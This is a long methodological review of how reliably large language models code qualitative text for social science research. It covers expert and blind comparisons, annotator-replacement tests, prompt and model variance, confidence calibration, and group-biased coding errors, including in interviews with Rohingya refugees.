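In Törnberg's American comparison, the expert majority misclassified 70 of the 500 messages and GPT-4 misclassified 33, so GPT-4 was right and the experts were wrong on at least 37. If the experts' answers had been used as reference labels, all of these would have counted as errors by GPT-4. GPT-4 was also more accurate than the trained classifiers in all 11 countries that Törnberg tested, though the difference was not always significant. Törnberg compared GPT-4 with people only on the American messages.

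This version of GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. But they show that a model could already outperform experts on this task in 2023.

GPT-4's accuracy is puzzling because Törnberg writes that a significant share of the messages, such as birthday wishes to staff, were nearly impossible to guess. If GPT-4 guessed at random on those and got everything else right, they could make up only about 13% of the sample. The model may have picked up cues that people missed, or it may have seen some of the messages in training, next to their authors' names. Törnberg ran a corresponding analysis on randomly selected users, whose party is not public, to verify that the model did similarly well on them.

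A larger doubt is whether guessing a party resembles coding. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that the author of a message marking Down Syndrome Awareness Month was a Democrat. GPT-4 correctly answered Republican, and explained that Republican support for people with Down syndrome is sometimes connected to opposition to abortion. That is a good guess about the author, but a coder deciding whether the message opposes abortion should say no, because it does not mention abortion. Any clue that correlates with party can help in guessing a party, but in most coding the coder has to set such clues aside, as GABRIEL did when it rated left-wing speeches that left out the environment.

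Törnberg's test shows that GPT-4 could use a good deal of information about American politics and identify implied meaning, both of which help a coder. The test does not show whether GPT-4 could apply a definition of populism better than a political scientist, because no public record lists which speeches are populist.

For some constructs, researchers can evaluate a model's scores against a related outcome, without treating human scores as correct. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, describe a study in which trainee tutors wrote what they would say to a student who had made a mathematical error, and also answered multiple-choice questions about the same skill. Human scores for the written answers correlated with the multiple-choice results at 0.42. Scores from GPT-4o correlated at 0.41, and scores from LearnLM, a Google model for education, at 0.48. With 88 participants,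 the 95% interval for the human correlation is about 0.23 to 0.58, so the differences are too small to rank the three.

### A blind comparison of teachers' messages

Where no such outcome exists, an expert can compare the codes directly. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agreement Is Not Quality* with 2,560 messages from conversations between educators and an AI platform for schools. Their codebook had 72 codes for what educators use AI for, including "Grading", "Unit Planning" and "Tiered Scaffolding" (support for several levels of ability). A message could have several codes and had about two on average.

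Three people with training in education coded the messages after three rounds of joint practice. They also wrote the code definitions that the models received. The five models were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and the much older GPT-4o.

On the roughly 285 messages that all three people coded, their average Jaccard similarity was 0.52. The average between people and models was only 0.30. The models agreed with one another about as well as the people did, with similarities from 0.37 to 0.68 depending on the pair. The low similarity between people and models could therefore mean that the models coded badly, which is the usual conclusion, or that they shared a different reading of the codebook.

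Liu and colleagues then asked an education researcher with school teaching experience, who had taken no part in the coding, to compare 855 pairs of code sets. The two sets in each pair were for the same message, and the expert saw them in random order with no sign of who or what had produced them. The expert could prefer either set, call both adequate or call neither adequate. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert preferred one set in 515 of these pairs, and chose the human codes in 265 of the 515 (51.5%).

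### Differences between models

The models differed greatly, although the overall split was even. The table compares each model's agreement with the human coders and its success in the blind comparisons.

| Model | Jaccard similarity with human coders | Decided comparisons won against human coders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
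| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |

The top three models won 171 of 310 decided comparisons (55%), and the other two won 79 of 205 (39%). The human coders' overall win rate of 51.5% therefore depends on which models Liu and colleagues included. Without the two weaker models, the study would have reported a small lead for the models. GPT-4o's losses are unsurprising, since it gave no code to 41% of messages, compared with 2% for the human coders.

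The table also qualifies the claim in the study's title. Agreement with the human coders was a misleading measure of how the better models compared with people, but it separated the better models from the worse, so it remains useful for choosing between models.

To rank all eight sources together, Liu and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry method, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their games. It gives each source a score β, chosen so that the scores fit the observed wins and losses as well as possible, where

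P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βi − βj))

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 0.351, just above the best human coder at 0.288. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 ranked above the other two human coders. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked below all three human coders, and GPT-4o came last at −0.524. According to the formula, Opus would beat the best human coder in 52% of comparisons and would beat GPT-4o in 71%.

Liu and colleagues stress that the gap between the best and worst models is fourteen times the gap between the best model and the best person. The ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because it compares the full range of the models with the distance between two adjacent results at the top. But they rightly conclude that a team could get much worse codes than its own coders would produce if it picks a model for its price without trying it on its own codebook.

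### Which codes each side won

For codes that appeared in only one of the two sets, Liu and colleagues also counted how often the expert preferred the set that contained the code. The expert preferred the set with "Tiered Scaffolding" 86% of the time when a human coder had applied it, but only 27% of the time when a model had. Models also applied "Generate Summative Assessments" too freely, since a teacher who asks for a quiz may want it for practice and not for a final grade. Both codes require the coder to infer a purpose the teacher has not stated.

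For "Inquiry and Deep Questions", by contrast, the expert preferred the set with the code 65% of the time when a model had applied it and 23% when a person had. On "ELA Skills Development", which covers reading and writing skills, the human coders agreed with one another fairly well (0.48), yet the expert sided with the models' use of the code twice as often as with theirs (61% against 30%). Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders had learned to apply the code too narrowly. If they are right, the coders shared an error that an agreement score cannot reveal.

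They turned these results into a division of labour.

| Group | Codes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A model can code, with little or no review | 6 | High agreement, and the expert accepted the models' use at least about as often |
| A model codes and people check uncertain cases | 16 | Moderate agreement |
| A model is preferable to a person | 12 | Low agreement, and the expert favoured the models |
| A person is needed | 15 | The expert favoured people by two to five times |

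Deciding code by code how much to rely on a model is more useful than the particular lists. The expert judged whole sets of codes, so a code could win or lose because of the others beside it. The typical code also had only 18 contested pairs, and a result of 12 out of 18 has a 95% interval from about 41% to 87%. "Unit Planning" is listed as a code that a model can handle alone, but the evidence against the human coders comes from only three messages. The groups cover only 49 of the 72 codes, and they pool strong models with weak ones. A team that wanted to use such groups would have to confirm them on new messages, with the model it planned to use.

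For the 16 codes in the second group, Liu and colleagues suggest that people check only the codes about which the model reports low confidence. Across the models, human coders had assigned the same code in 66% of cases where the model's stated confidence was at least 0.9, and in 29% of cases where it was below 0.7. For Claude Opus 4.8, agreement rose steadily from 17% in its lowest confidence band to 83% in its highest. Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence scores were less informative. More than 91% of them were at least 0.7, and agreement hardly changed between 0.5 and 0.9. GPT-4o's confidence never went above 0.9, so if people checked every code below that level, they would have to check all of its codes.

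These figures measure confidence against the human codes, which the rest of the study treats as fallible. They do not show whether the expert is more likely to accept a model's codes when the model is confident. On "Inquiry and Deep Questions", a confident model may well be right when it disagrees with the human coders.

### One expert's verdict

The blind comparison still depends on the judgement of one human expert. One of the three coders also had a doctorate in education, so it is not obvious why the expert's reading should count for more. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the coders.

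A study by Nahum and colleagues (2024), which Thomas and colleagues describe, shows how much experts can differ. Two experts checked labels that conflicted with the answers of several language models, without seeing the original labels or the models' answers. They only had to decide whether a text was factually consistent, which is a simpler question than which of two code sets is better. Their agreement before discussion, measured with a version of kappa, was 0.486. These cases were harder than most because they were disputed, but the pairs in which a person and a model coded a message differently are disputed cases too.

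The expert and the models may also both have lacked some of the coders' rules. During their joint practice, the three coders recorded decisions about borderline cases and built up their own protocol. If some of those decisions were never added to the written definitions, the models could not have followed them, and an expert who had missed the practice sessions would not have known them. An apparent shared bias among the coders could then have been a deliberate rule. Liu and colleagues could test this by showing the expert the protocol and repeating some of the comparisons.

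Two of the seven authors work for Colleague AI, a company that offers AI tools to teachers, and the paper does not name the platform that supplied the messages. The blind design makes it hard for a commercial interest to influence the expert's choices, but it offers less protection for earlier decisions, such as which models and which expert to include.

The result of 51.5% does not differ significantly from 50%, but this does not prove that the human and machine codes were equally good. The 95% interval runs from 47.0% to 55.9%, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the models to a human lead of about 56 to 44. To show equality, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would be unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. This study would have narrowly missed a margin of five points either side of 50% but easily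 met a margin of ten. The interval also covers only the chance involved in drawing these pairs, and does not measure how much a second expert or a second codebook would have changed the result.

### Can a model take one coder's place?

Calderon and colleagues address the problem of margins directly with their alternative annotator test. It checks whether a model represents a group of coders better than one of the group's own members does, so the standard still comes from the coders. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 passages that they have all coded.

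The researcher first sets one coder aside, say Ana. For each passage, the researcher checks whether Ana's code or the model's code matches more of the codes from the remaining coders. Let ρm be the share of passages on which the model did at least as well as Ana, and ρa the share on which Ana did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats Ana if a significance test supports

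ρm > ρa − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The researcher repeats this for every coder, with a correction for running several tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that, out of 100 passages, the model and Ana tie on 73, Ana does better on 15 and the model does better on 12. Then ρm is 0.85 and ρa is 0.88. The model beats Ana with an allowance of 0.2 (p < 0.001 before the correction) but not with an allowance of 0.1 (p = 0.09).

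Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 when the coders are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more money. Oddly, this lets a model fall further behind an expert than behind a crowd worker and still count as a replacement. A researcher who sets the allowance after seeing the results can get almost any answer. In Calderon and colleagues' data, nearly every model passed in nearly every case when the allowance exceeded 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was under 0.05.

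They tested six models on ten data sets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Success also varied within data sets. When the models judged ten aspects of how well a chatbot had supported young queer people, all of them passed on sensitivity but failed on four others.

A newer version has looser data requirements because different people can code different passages. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) measure agreement among three people, replace one person's code with the model's, and measure agreement again. By default, the test allows disagreement to grow by up to 10%. They tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, sound and video. With a standard prompt, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and data set passed, and with each model's best prompt, 95 did. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 data sets, but no model passed on persuasion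 or loneliness.

Neither version solves the problem of errors that the model shares with the human coders. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the codes are categories, the best possible model under their test always gives the majority's code. A model can therefore outperform an individual coder, but being right when the majority is wrong can only count against it. Omar and colleagues likewise warn that their test cannot detect shared errors.

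The two approaches gave conflicting results on the messages from educators. Of the five models, Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed most with the human coders, at 0.34. If it replaced one coder in a panel of three, average agreement would fall from 0.52 to roughly 0.40. Disagreement would rise by 25%, from 0.48 to 0.60, so Gemini and the other four models would almost certainly fail the test of Omar and colleagues. Yet the blinded expert preferred Gemini's codes to the human ones more often than not. Which result should count depends on whether the researcher trusts the coders' shared reading of the codebook or the expert's.

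### When coders disagree for good reasons

The tests so far are designed to find the best code for each passage, but some passages may not have one. For example, one reader can interpret a sarcastic comment as amused and another as annoyed, and a researcher studying how people react to such comments would want to keep both interpretations.

Not all disagreement between coders is worth keeping. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by careless work, ambiguity or missing information from truly subjective disagreement. Repeating the task helps to tell them apart, because a careless coder will often give a different code the second time, while one with a settled view will not. Knowing who the coders are also helps. On a data set about the safety of chatbot conversations, Omar and colleagues found four models that passed their test when all coders were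 pooled, but three of the four failed when compared with Latinx coders alone. A research team that relied on the pooled result and replaced its coders with one of those three models would have lost the Latinx coders' view without noticing.

A model could in principle estimate how much people disagree, by predicting what share of them would apply a code. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. It compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models trained on problems with a single checkable answer. The reasoning models estimated the split less accurately than the chat models on the texts that divided people most. The reasoning modes that raised agreement with human coders in other studies may therefore make a model worse at detecting disagreement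 among people.

Running a model many times is no substitute for asking several people. For *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 40 answers from each of four language models for each of 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had labelled for emotion. The models' answers varied somewhat more on comments where people disagreed, but the correlation between the two was only 0.20 to 0.24. A small classifier trained on the same kind of labels reached 0.47. All four language models were small or low-cost, and larger models might do better.

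Disagreement among models can also show where a codebook needs revision. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models apply an early codebook to 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions. Experts then coded some of the cases on which the models disagreed most and explained their reasons, and a model used the explanations to rewrite the codebook. The models matched expert labels on 64.9% of utterances with the new codebook, compared with 57.8% with a codebook that two experts had revised by hand over six months.

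The new codebook took the experts only a few hours. But their labels again served as the answer key, so the gain may partly reflect closer imitation of those experts. The method also misses passages on which all the models make the same mistake. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 32% of the codes that people assigned were not assigned by any model, and a search for disagreement between models would have missed many of them.

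## Experiments that repeat or vary the same coding task

A researcher who uses a model to code the same interviews with the same codebook in March and again in June may find that some passages have changed category. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, distinguish variation between repeats of one request, between prompts and between models. Commercial models add a fourth source of variation, because a vendor can change the model behind a name without announcing it.

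Experiments that vary a coding task require few resources because they need no human codes. The researcher changes one thing about the task, has the model code the same passages again, and calculates the agreement between the two sets of codes. This agreement measures only reliability, because the experiment doesn't compare the codes with the construct they are meant to capture.

### The same request, repeated

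A model calculates a probability for each possible code, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Suppose a model can return either "disrespect" or "no code" for a passage, and gives "disrespect" a probability of p. At temperature T, it returns "disrespect" with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

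If a model labels a passage "disrespect" in 55% of runs at a temperature of 1, it does so in 88% of runs at a temperature of 0.1. If it does so in 95% of runs at 1, it does so in practically every run at 0.1. At low temperatures, labels therefore still vary somewhat between runs for borderline passages, but hardly at all for clear ones.

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable code, so every run should give the same result, but in practice results may differ. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, explain that the probabilities vary slightly between runs because graphics processors do many calculations in parallel with rounded numbers, and because some models send text through different internal components from one run to the next. These small differences can change the code a passage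 receives when two codes are almost equally likely. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a study by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

Messing points out that setting the temperature to zero also hides uncertainty. A code with a probability of 51% looks as certain in the output as one with a probability of 99%.

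In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge the same machine-written text three times with identical settings, and the judgments varied between runs much more than most users would expect. One task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source article. The other was to choose the better of two chatbot conversations or call a tie. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between the three runs, and accuracy on the summaries, where guessing would score 50%.

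| | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha between runs, summaries | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Alpha between runs, conversations | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy, average single run | 59.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy, majority of three runs | 61.4% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Accuracy, random sampling turned off | 58.4% | 69.3% | 79.2% |

Llama was the least consistent model and did little better than guessing, so part of its inconsistency probably came from being unable to do the task. Human judges also found the conversations hard, agreeing with one another at an alpha of only 0.48. Nobody measured how often a person would change their own verdict on a second reading.

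Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off random sampling lowers accuracy, but the drop from a single run with sampling was at most 0.7 points, no larger than the usual variation between runs. Taking the majority answer from three runs produced a clearer gain of 1.2 to 2.5 points. Marston and colleagues similarly took each configuration's most frequent answer from seven runs.

Other experiments found better consistency. Barrie and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeat 12 tasks 30 times each at a temperature of 0.1, on up to 500 texts per task. Agreement was high on most tasks. It was lowest when the model had to guess whether a voter chose Biden or Trump from a profile that left out party and ideology, which gave it little relevant information. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the consistency of 16 models that compared pairs of chatbot answers at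 temperature zero. Average consistency was 0.94 on one set of pairs and 0.91 on a harder set.

These experiments differ in model, task and temperature, so no single figure describes how consistent models are. A researcher can measure a model's consistency on a particular project by having it code the same sample three times. More runs are rarely necessary, since Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten and got much the same alpha.

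### Reworded prompts

Researchers disagree more about prompt wording. Asirvatham and colleagues found that GABRIEL's standard prompts gave much the same results as very simple ones, and they conclude that the exact prompt hardly matters as long as the prompts are well formed and mean the same thing. Changing the definition of a code should change the ratings.

Barrie and colleagues found less reassuring results. They wrote one prompt for each of 12 tasks and used a paraphrasing program to produce variants, some close to the original and others far from it. GPT-3.5 then coded the same texts with every variant. Their prompt stability score is Krippendorff's alpha, calculated by treating the prompts as coders. On seven of the 12 tasks, the score fell quickly below 0.8 or fluctuated considerably, even when the variants were close to the original. These tasks included coding the tone of news articles,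 the stance of tweets towards Trump, and the issue that survey respondents considered most important. They did not include coding populism in senators' tweets, although one might expect the coding of such an abstract construct to be sensitive to the prompt's wording.

Some of this instability came from the format of the answers and had little to do with their meaning. In the survey task, the model often returned something other than the required category number, and agreement improved sharply when Barrie and colleagues removed these answers. Removing malformed answers hardly helped with the voter profiles, where the task itself caused the instability.

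Messing had the same problem with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Across four prompts, the models' accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the overall score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran on until the software cut them off. Messing excluded that prompt. Including it and counting its unfinished answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. The measured effect of wording can therefore depend heavily on which prompts the experimenter counts as rewordings.

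Model choice probably explains more of the conflict. Asirvatham and colleagues used newer GPT models, while Barrie and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5. When Barrie and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a small DeepSeek model on party manifestos, the DeepSeek model's codes became unstable much sooner as the prompts became less similar to the original.

Wording also matters more when instructions are vague. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven models and found that some were sensitive to slight rewording, but that more detailed instructions made them more consistent. If a prompt for labeling tweets as "negative" doesn't specify whether sarcasm or bad news counts, replacing a word with a synonym can change the labels. A codebook entry with inclusion and exclusion rules makes this less likely.

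### A different model, or a new version

Replacing the model usually changes the results more than rewording the prompt does. In the refugee transcripts that Marston and colleagues used, agreement with the human codes ranged from 0.17 to 0.92 depending on the configuration. A model that is good at one task can also be poor at another. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 models by their agreement with human labels. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences between chatbot answers, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Its agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.47 to 0.28. Part of its fall in rank reflects how close the models were on MT-Bench, where kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 and tiny differences decided the ranking.

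A vendor's update can have a similar effect without the researcher choosing it. Norman and colleagues warn that vendors sometimes change hosted models silently, but they ran all their tests within five weeks and did not measure this drift. Differences between announced versions give a rough idea of how much such a change could matter. On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, kappa for the same three models was 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46.

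The three models may have given different verdicts despite their stable scores on MT-Bench, because two models can be equally accurate and err on different items. A researcher who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a change that affects hundreds of codes. It is safer to save the model's codes for a fixed set of passages, have the model code those passages again at the end of the project, and check whether agreement is lower than it was between repeated runs at the start. Using an open model stored on the researcher's own computer avoids silent updates.

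### Why larger samples can mislead

Social scientists usually deal with measurement noise by collecting more data. Messing shows why this fails when the noise comes from the choice of configuration. Suppose a researcher estimates the share of populist speeches by coding N speeches with V prompts and M models, R times each. In simplified form, the variance of the estimate is

σ²(speech)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(model)/M + σ²(speech × model)/(N × M) + σ²(prompt × model)/(V × M) + σ²(other noise)/(N × V × M × R)

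Each σ² is the variance from one source or from a combination of sources, such as when one model codes one kind of speech unusually strictly. Coding more speeches shrinks only the terms divided by N, so the variance from the prompt, the model and their combination remains.

The ordinary standard error leaves out this remaining part. Suppose that about half of the speeches are populist, and that estimates from different reasonable configurations have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A researcher who uses one configuration would get the following results, where the "true share" is the average over all reasonable configurations.

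| Speeches coded | Ordinary standard error | Actual standard error | Ordinary 95% intervals that contain the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 6.4 points | 87% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 4.7 points | 70% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 4.1 points | 37% |

Coding more speeches narrows the interval but leaves the estimate off by several points. Coding 10,000 speeches with one configuration would leave an actual standard error of 4.0 points. Coding 2,500 speeches with four configurations would take the same number of requests and reduce the standard error to 2.2 points.

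Messing found this pattern in simulations based on pairs of chatbot answers that three models had each judged with five prompts. With 100 comparisons, intervals from one model and one prompt had reasonable coverage of the average over all the models and prompts, but with 2,000 comparisons only 78% of the nominal 95% intervals contained it. In two other applications, on the safety of chatbot answers and on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the correct ones.

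The safety application used 141 chatbot answers from AILuminate, a benchmark published by the non-profit MLCommons, which paid Messing's salary for the work. Three models judged whether each answer was safe. The table shows the main sources of variance in the overall safety score.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge model | 43.8% |
| Differences between answers | 20.8% |
| Judges differing on particular answers | 16.7% |
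| Judges reacting differently to a rewording | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording, averaged over judges | under 0.5% |

The last two rows help reconcile the findings on wording. A rewording that makes one model stricter and another more lenient will have almost no effect on average, but a researcher who uses only one of the models gets the full shift. Wording can therefore still affect a single-model study, despite Messing's figure of under 0.5%.

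Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and running each request eight times reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. For a similar task, researchers should spend any extra money on other models before repeating the same request.

These shares depend on the task. Nearly all the answers were safe, so a few borderline cases determined how much the judges differed. Three judges are also a small sample for estimating variation between models. In the MMLU exam, which was scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

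Averaging also makes sense only if all the models are reasonably good. Averaging Gemini 3.1 Pro with Mistral Large 3 on the refugee transcripts would make the codes worse, so a researcher who had compared both models with human codes would use Gemini alone. Messing's calculation measures how far the models differ, and Messing acknowledges that researchers need human labels or known answers to find out which model is right.

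### Small shifts in the average

Rewording a prompt may change many individual codes even when it barely changes the average. Suppose a model codes 500 speeches from each of two parties for populism, first with prompt A and then with prompt B, a rewording of A.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Populist speeches, first party | 165 (33.0%) | 162 (32.4%) |
| Populist speeches, second party | 135 (27.0%) | 140 (28.0%) |
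| Populist speeches, both parties | 300 (30.0%) | 302 (30.2%) |
| Difference between parties | 6.0 points (p = 0.04) | 4.4 points (p = 0.13) |

The overall share moves by 0.2 points, which most researchers would call stable, even though 40 speeches might have lost the code while 42 others gained it. Agreement between the two prompts would still be 92%, with a kappa just above 0.80, so the coding would meet Krippendorff's customary standard.

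The difference between the parties, however, is statistically significant with prompt A and not with prompt B. A shift of this size would not overturn a strong finding, but whether a marginal finding is significant can depend on which prompt the researcher used. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the one that gives a significant result is engaging in LLM hacking.

The changed codes matter even more to a researcher who works with individual passages. Someone who plans to quote the populist speeches or interview the politicians who gave them would have a noticeably different list. In Messing's safety data, random variation between runs was likewise large for single answers, but it contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall score because it averaged out over the 141 answers.

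### Consistent but wrong

A model can be highly consistent between runs without being accurate. Norman and colleagues tested whether a model's choice between two chatbot answers depended on which answer came first. They showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased model should choose the first answer half the time. Of the 16 models tested for consistency, Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992, but its rate of choosing the first answer differed from 50% by 19 percentage points. On JudgeBench, its agreement with the correct answers was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as consistent, at 0.988, and its rate of choosing the first answer differed from 50% by about 12 points.

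Such a model returns the same answer on every run because the order of the options does not change. A model can also be consistent without this bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 for consistency and was off by only 4 points, but a researcher who looked only at consistency would have ranked Qwen 3 8B above it. Norman and colleagues switched off the reasoning modes of the models that had them, so these models might show less bias in normal use.

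A model may also favour codes near the top of the codebook. Researchers can detect this by shuffling the codes and coding the same passages again, but not by repeating the request unchanged.

In other cases the model may read the text correctly while the researcher misinterprets the score. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI. The organisations and individuals who wrote them had also answered survey questions about their concerns. A Qwen model rated each submission from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of being able to explain an AI system's decisions. The ratings were almost identical over five runs (reliability above 0.99), but their correlations with the survey answers were 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explanations.

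Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not attribute all of this to model error. Organisations write public submissions partly to influence regulators, and business associations expressed more concern there than in the survey. The prompt also asked how prominent a concern was in the text, while the survey asked how strong it was. A careful human coder might not have matched the survey any better. The ratings could be a good measure of what the organisations chose to emphasise in public, but using them to measure private concern would produce the same error on every run.

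### Stated confidence

Liu and colleagues suggest that people check only the codes to which a model assigns lower confidence. How well this works depends on how well stated confidence identifies errors. Confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the codes given with 90% confidence are correct.

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, tested this with eight models on 14 constructs, including politeness and formality. They counted a rating as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human rating, such as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They then grouped the ratings by stated confidence and calculated

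calibration error = Σ (share of ratings in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

The average error ranged from 0.34 for GPT-5-nano to 0.54 for Ministral 8B. GPT-5-mini's ratings had the highest correlation with human ratings, yet its calibration error was 0.47. A model would have an error that large if, for example, it gave every rating 90% confidence and only 43% were correct.

This definition of correctness is strict for constructs on which people disagree. People's politeness ratings, for example, can vary so much that a sensible rating could easily be more than 10 points from the average. Some of the calibration error therefore probably reflects this disagreement.

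Wang and colleagues also calculated confidence from how closely a model's repeated ratings clustered. On smaller samples, this measure was less well calibrated than stated confidence for seven of the eight models. For GPT-5-mini, the calibration error rose from 0.47 with stated confidence to 0.65 with this measure, because its repeated ratings often agreed with one another but were far from the human rating.

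Poorly calibrated confidence can still help a researcher decide what to check. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, and 30% of the time when it reports 80%. Both confidence figures are too high, but the lower one still marks the codes that are more likely to be wrong. In Liu and colleagues' study of educators' messages, the models' more confident codes matched the human codes more often. Researchers have to test whether this holds for each model and codebook by checking some of the confident codes as well as the doubtful ones.

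Discarding the codes a model is unsure of is riskier than checking them. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee by whether they favoured higher or lower interest rates. They then estimated how strongly the committee's stance was related to changes in consumer prices. The slope was 0.086 with human codes, 0.048 with all the model's ratings, and 0.026 with only the ratings above 90% confidence. This is one small model on one data set, but it shows that filtering by confidence can make an estimate worse. The sentences a model rates confidently are not a random sample, so removing the others changes what the researcher is measuring.

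Researchers can correct the confidence scores with hand-coded examples. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 per construct, and two standard methods reduced the calibration error, which had often been above 0.4, to about 0.03. But the corrected scores tended to cluster around the model's overall accuracy. If a model codes 60% of passages correctly, a confidence of 60% for every passage is perfectly calibrated, but researchers can't use it to choose which passages a person should reread.

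## Which errors models make, and how errors distort findings

If a model miscodes one passage in ten, the effect on the findings depends on which passages it gets wrong. Mistakes that fall mainly on one group of speakers can make groups look different when they are not, or hide a real difference. These errors are systematic because they depend on who is speaking or what the study compares, so they do not average out in a large data set. Researchers cannot detect them from an overall agreement score and have to compare the errors group by group.

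### Interviews with Rohingya refugees

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, made this comparison with interviews from Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, in which Rohingya refugee parents and Bangladeshi parents living nearby talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews by hand. They separated ambitions, which are concrete goals such as becoming a doctor, from aspirations, which are values such as living with dignity. Other codes recorded what parents knew, could afford or were doing to help the child. The analysis used 19 codes, any of which could apply to a single question and answer.

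In the 2023 preprint of the study, Ashwin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. For each code, the prompt gave a definition and four examples with reasons. They compared the models with iQual, a method that trains a small classifier for each code on the sociologists' labels. They scored the models and iQual on 200 hand-coded interviews held out of iQual's training.

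| | Average F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.54 | 96.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.29 | 85.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 0.27 | 85.1% |

F1 combines recall (the share of a code's true cases that the coder finds) with precision (the share of the coder's uses of that code that are correct). Many of the codes were rare, so every method scored higher on accuracy than on F1, but GPT-3.5 still made about three times as many mistakes as iQual.

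All three language models applied most codes too often, and they overused some codes much more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, but GPT-3.5 found them about 3 times as often. A researcher relying on GPT-3.5's codes would have underestimated how much religion mattered to these parents.

Ashwin and colleagues then tested whether each method's errors were related to characteristics of the interviewee, such as refugee status, sex, education and income. They found a relationship on many of the 19 codes for the language models but on only one for iQual, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level.

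These errors changed the findings. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low ambitions for their child's education more often than hosts did, and the child's sex made no significant difference. GPT-3.5's codes showed no significant difference between refugees and hosts, but suggested that parents expressed low ambitions more often for sons. When iQual coded the full set of interviews, parents expressed low ambitions less often for sons, a difference that was marginally significant. An aid organisation that relied on GPT-3.5's codes might have designed a programme for boys instead of refugees' children.

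The comparison favored iQual, which could learn from the other 589 hand-coded interviews, or roughly 7,400 questions and answers, while the language models had four examples per code. Some of those examples had little to do with life in a refugee camp. The code "high ability" covers parents who make extraordinary efforts for their child, and its examples include a parent who saves up for a science summer camp every year and another who works two jobs to pay for college. A refugee who skipped meals to pay a tutor would fit the definition but would not closely resemble the examples. Some of the language models' error may therefore have come from the prompts.

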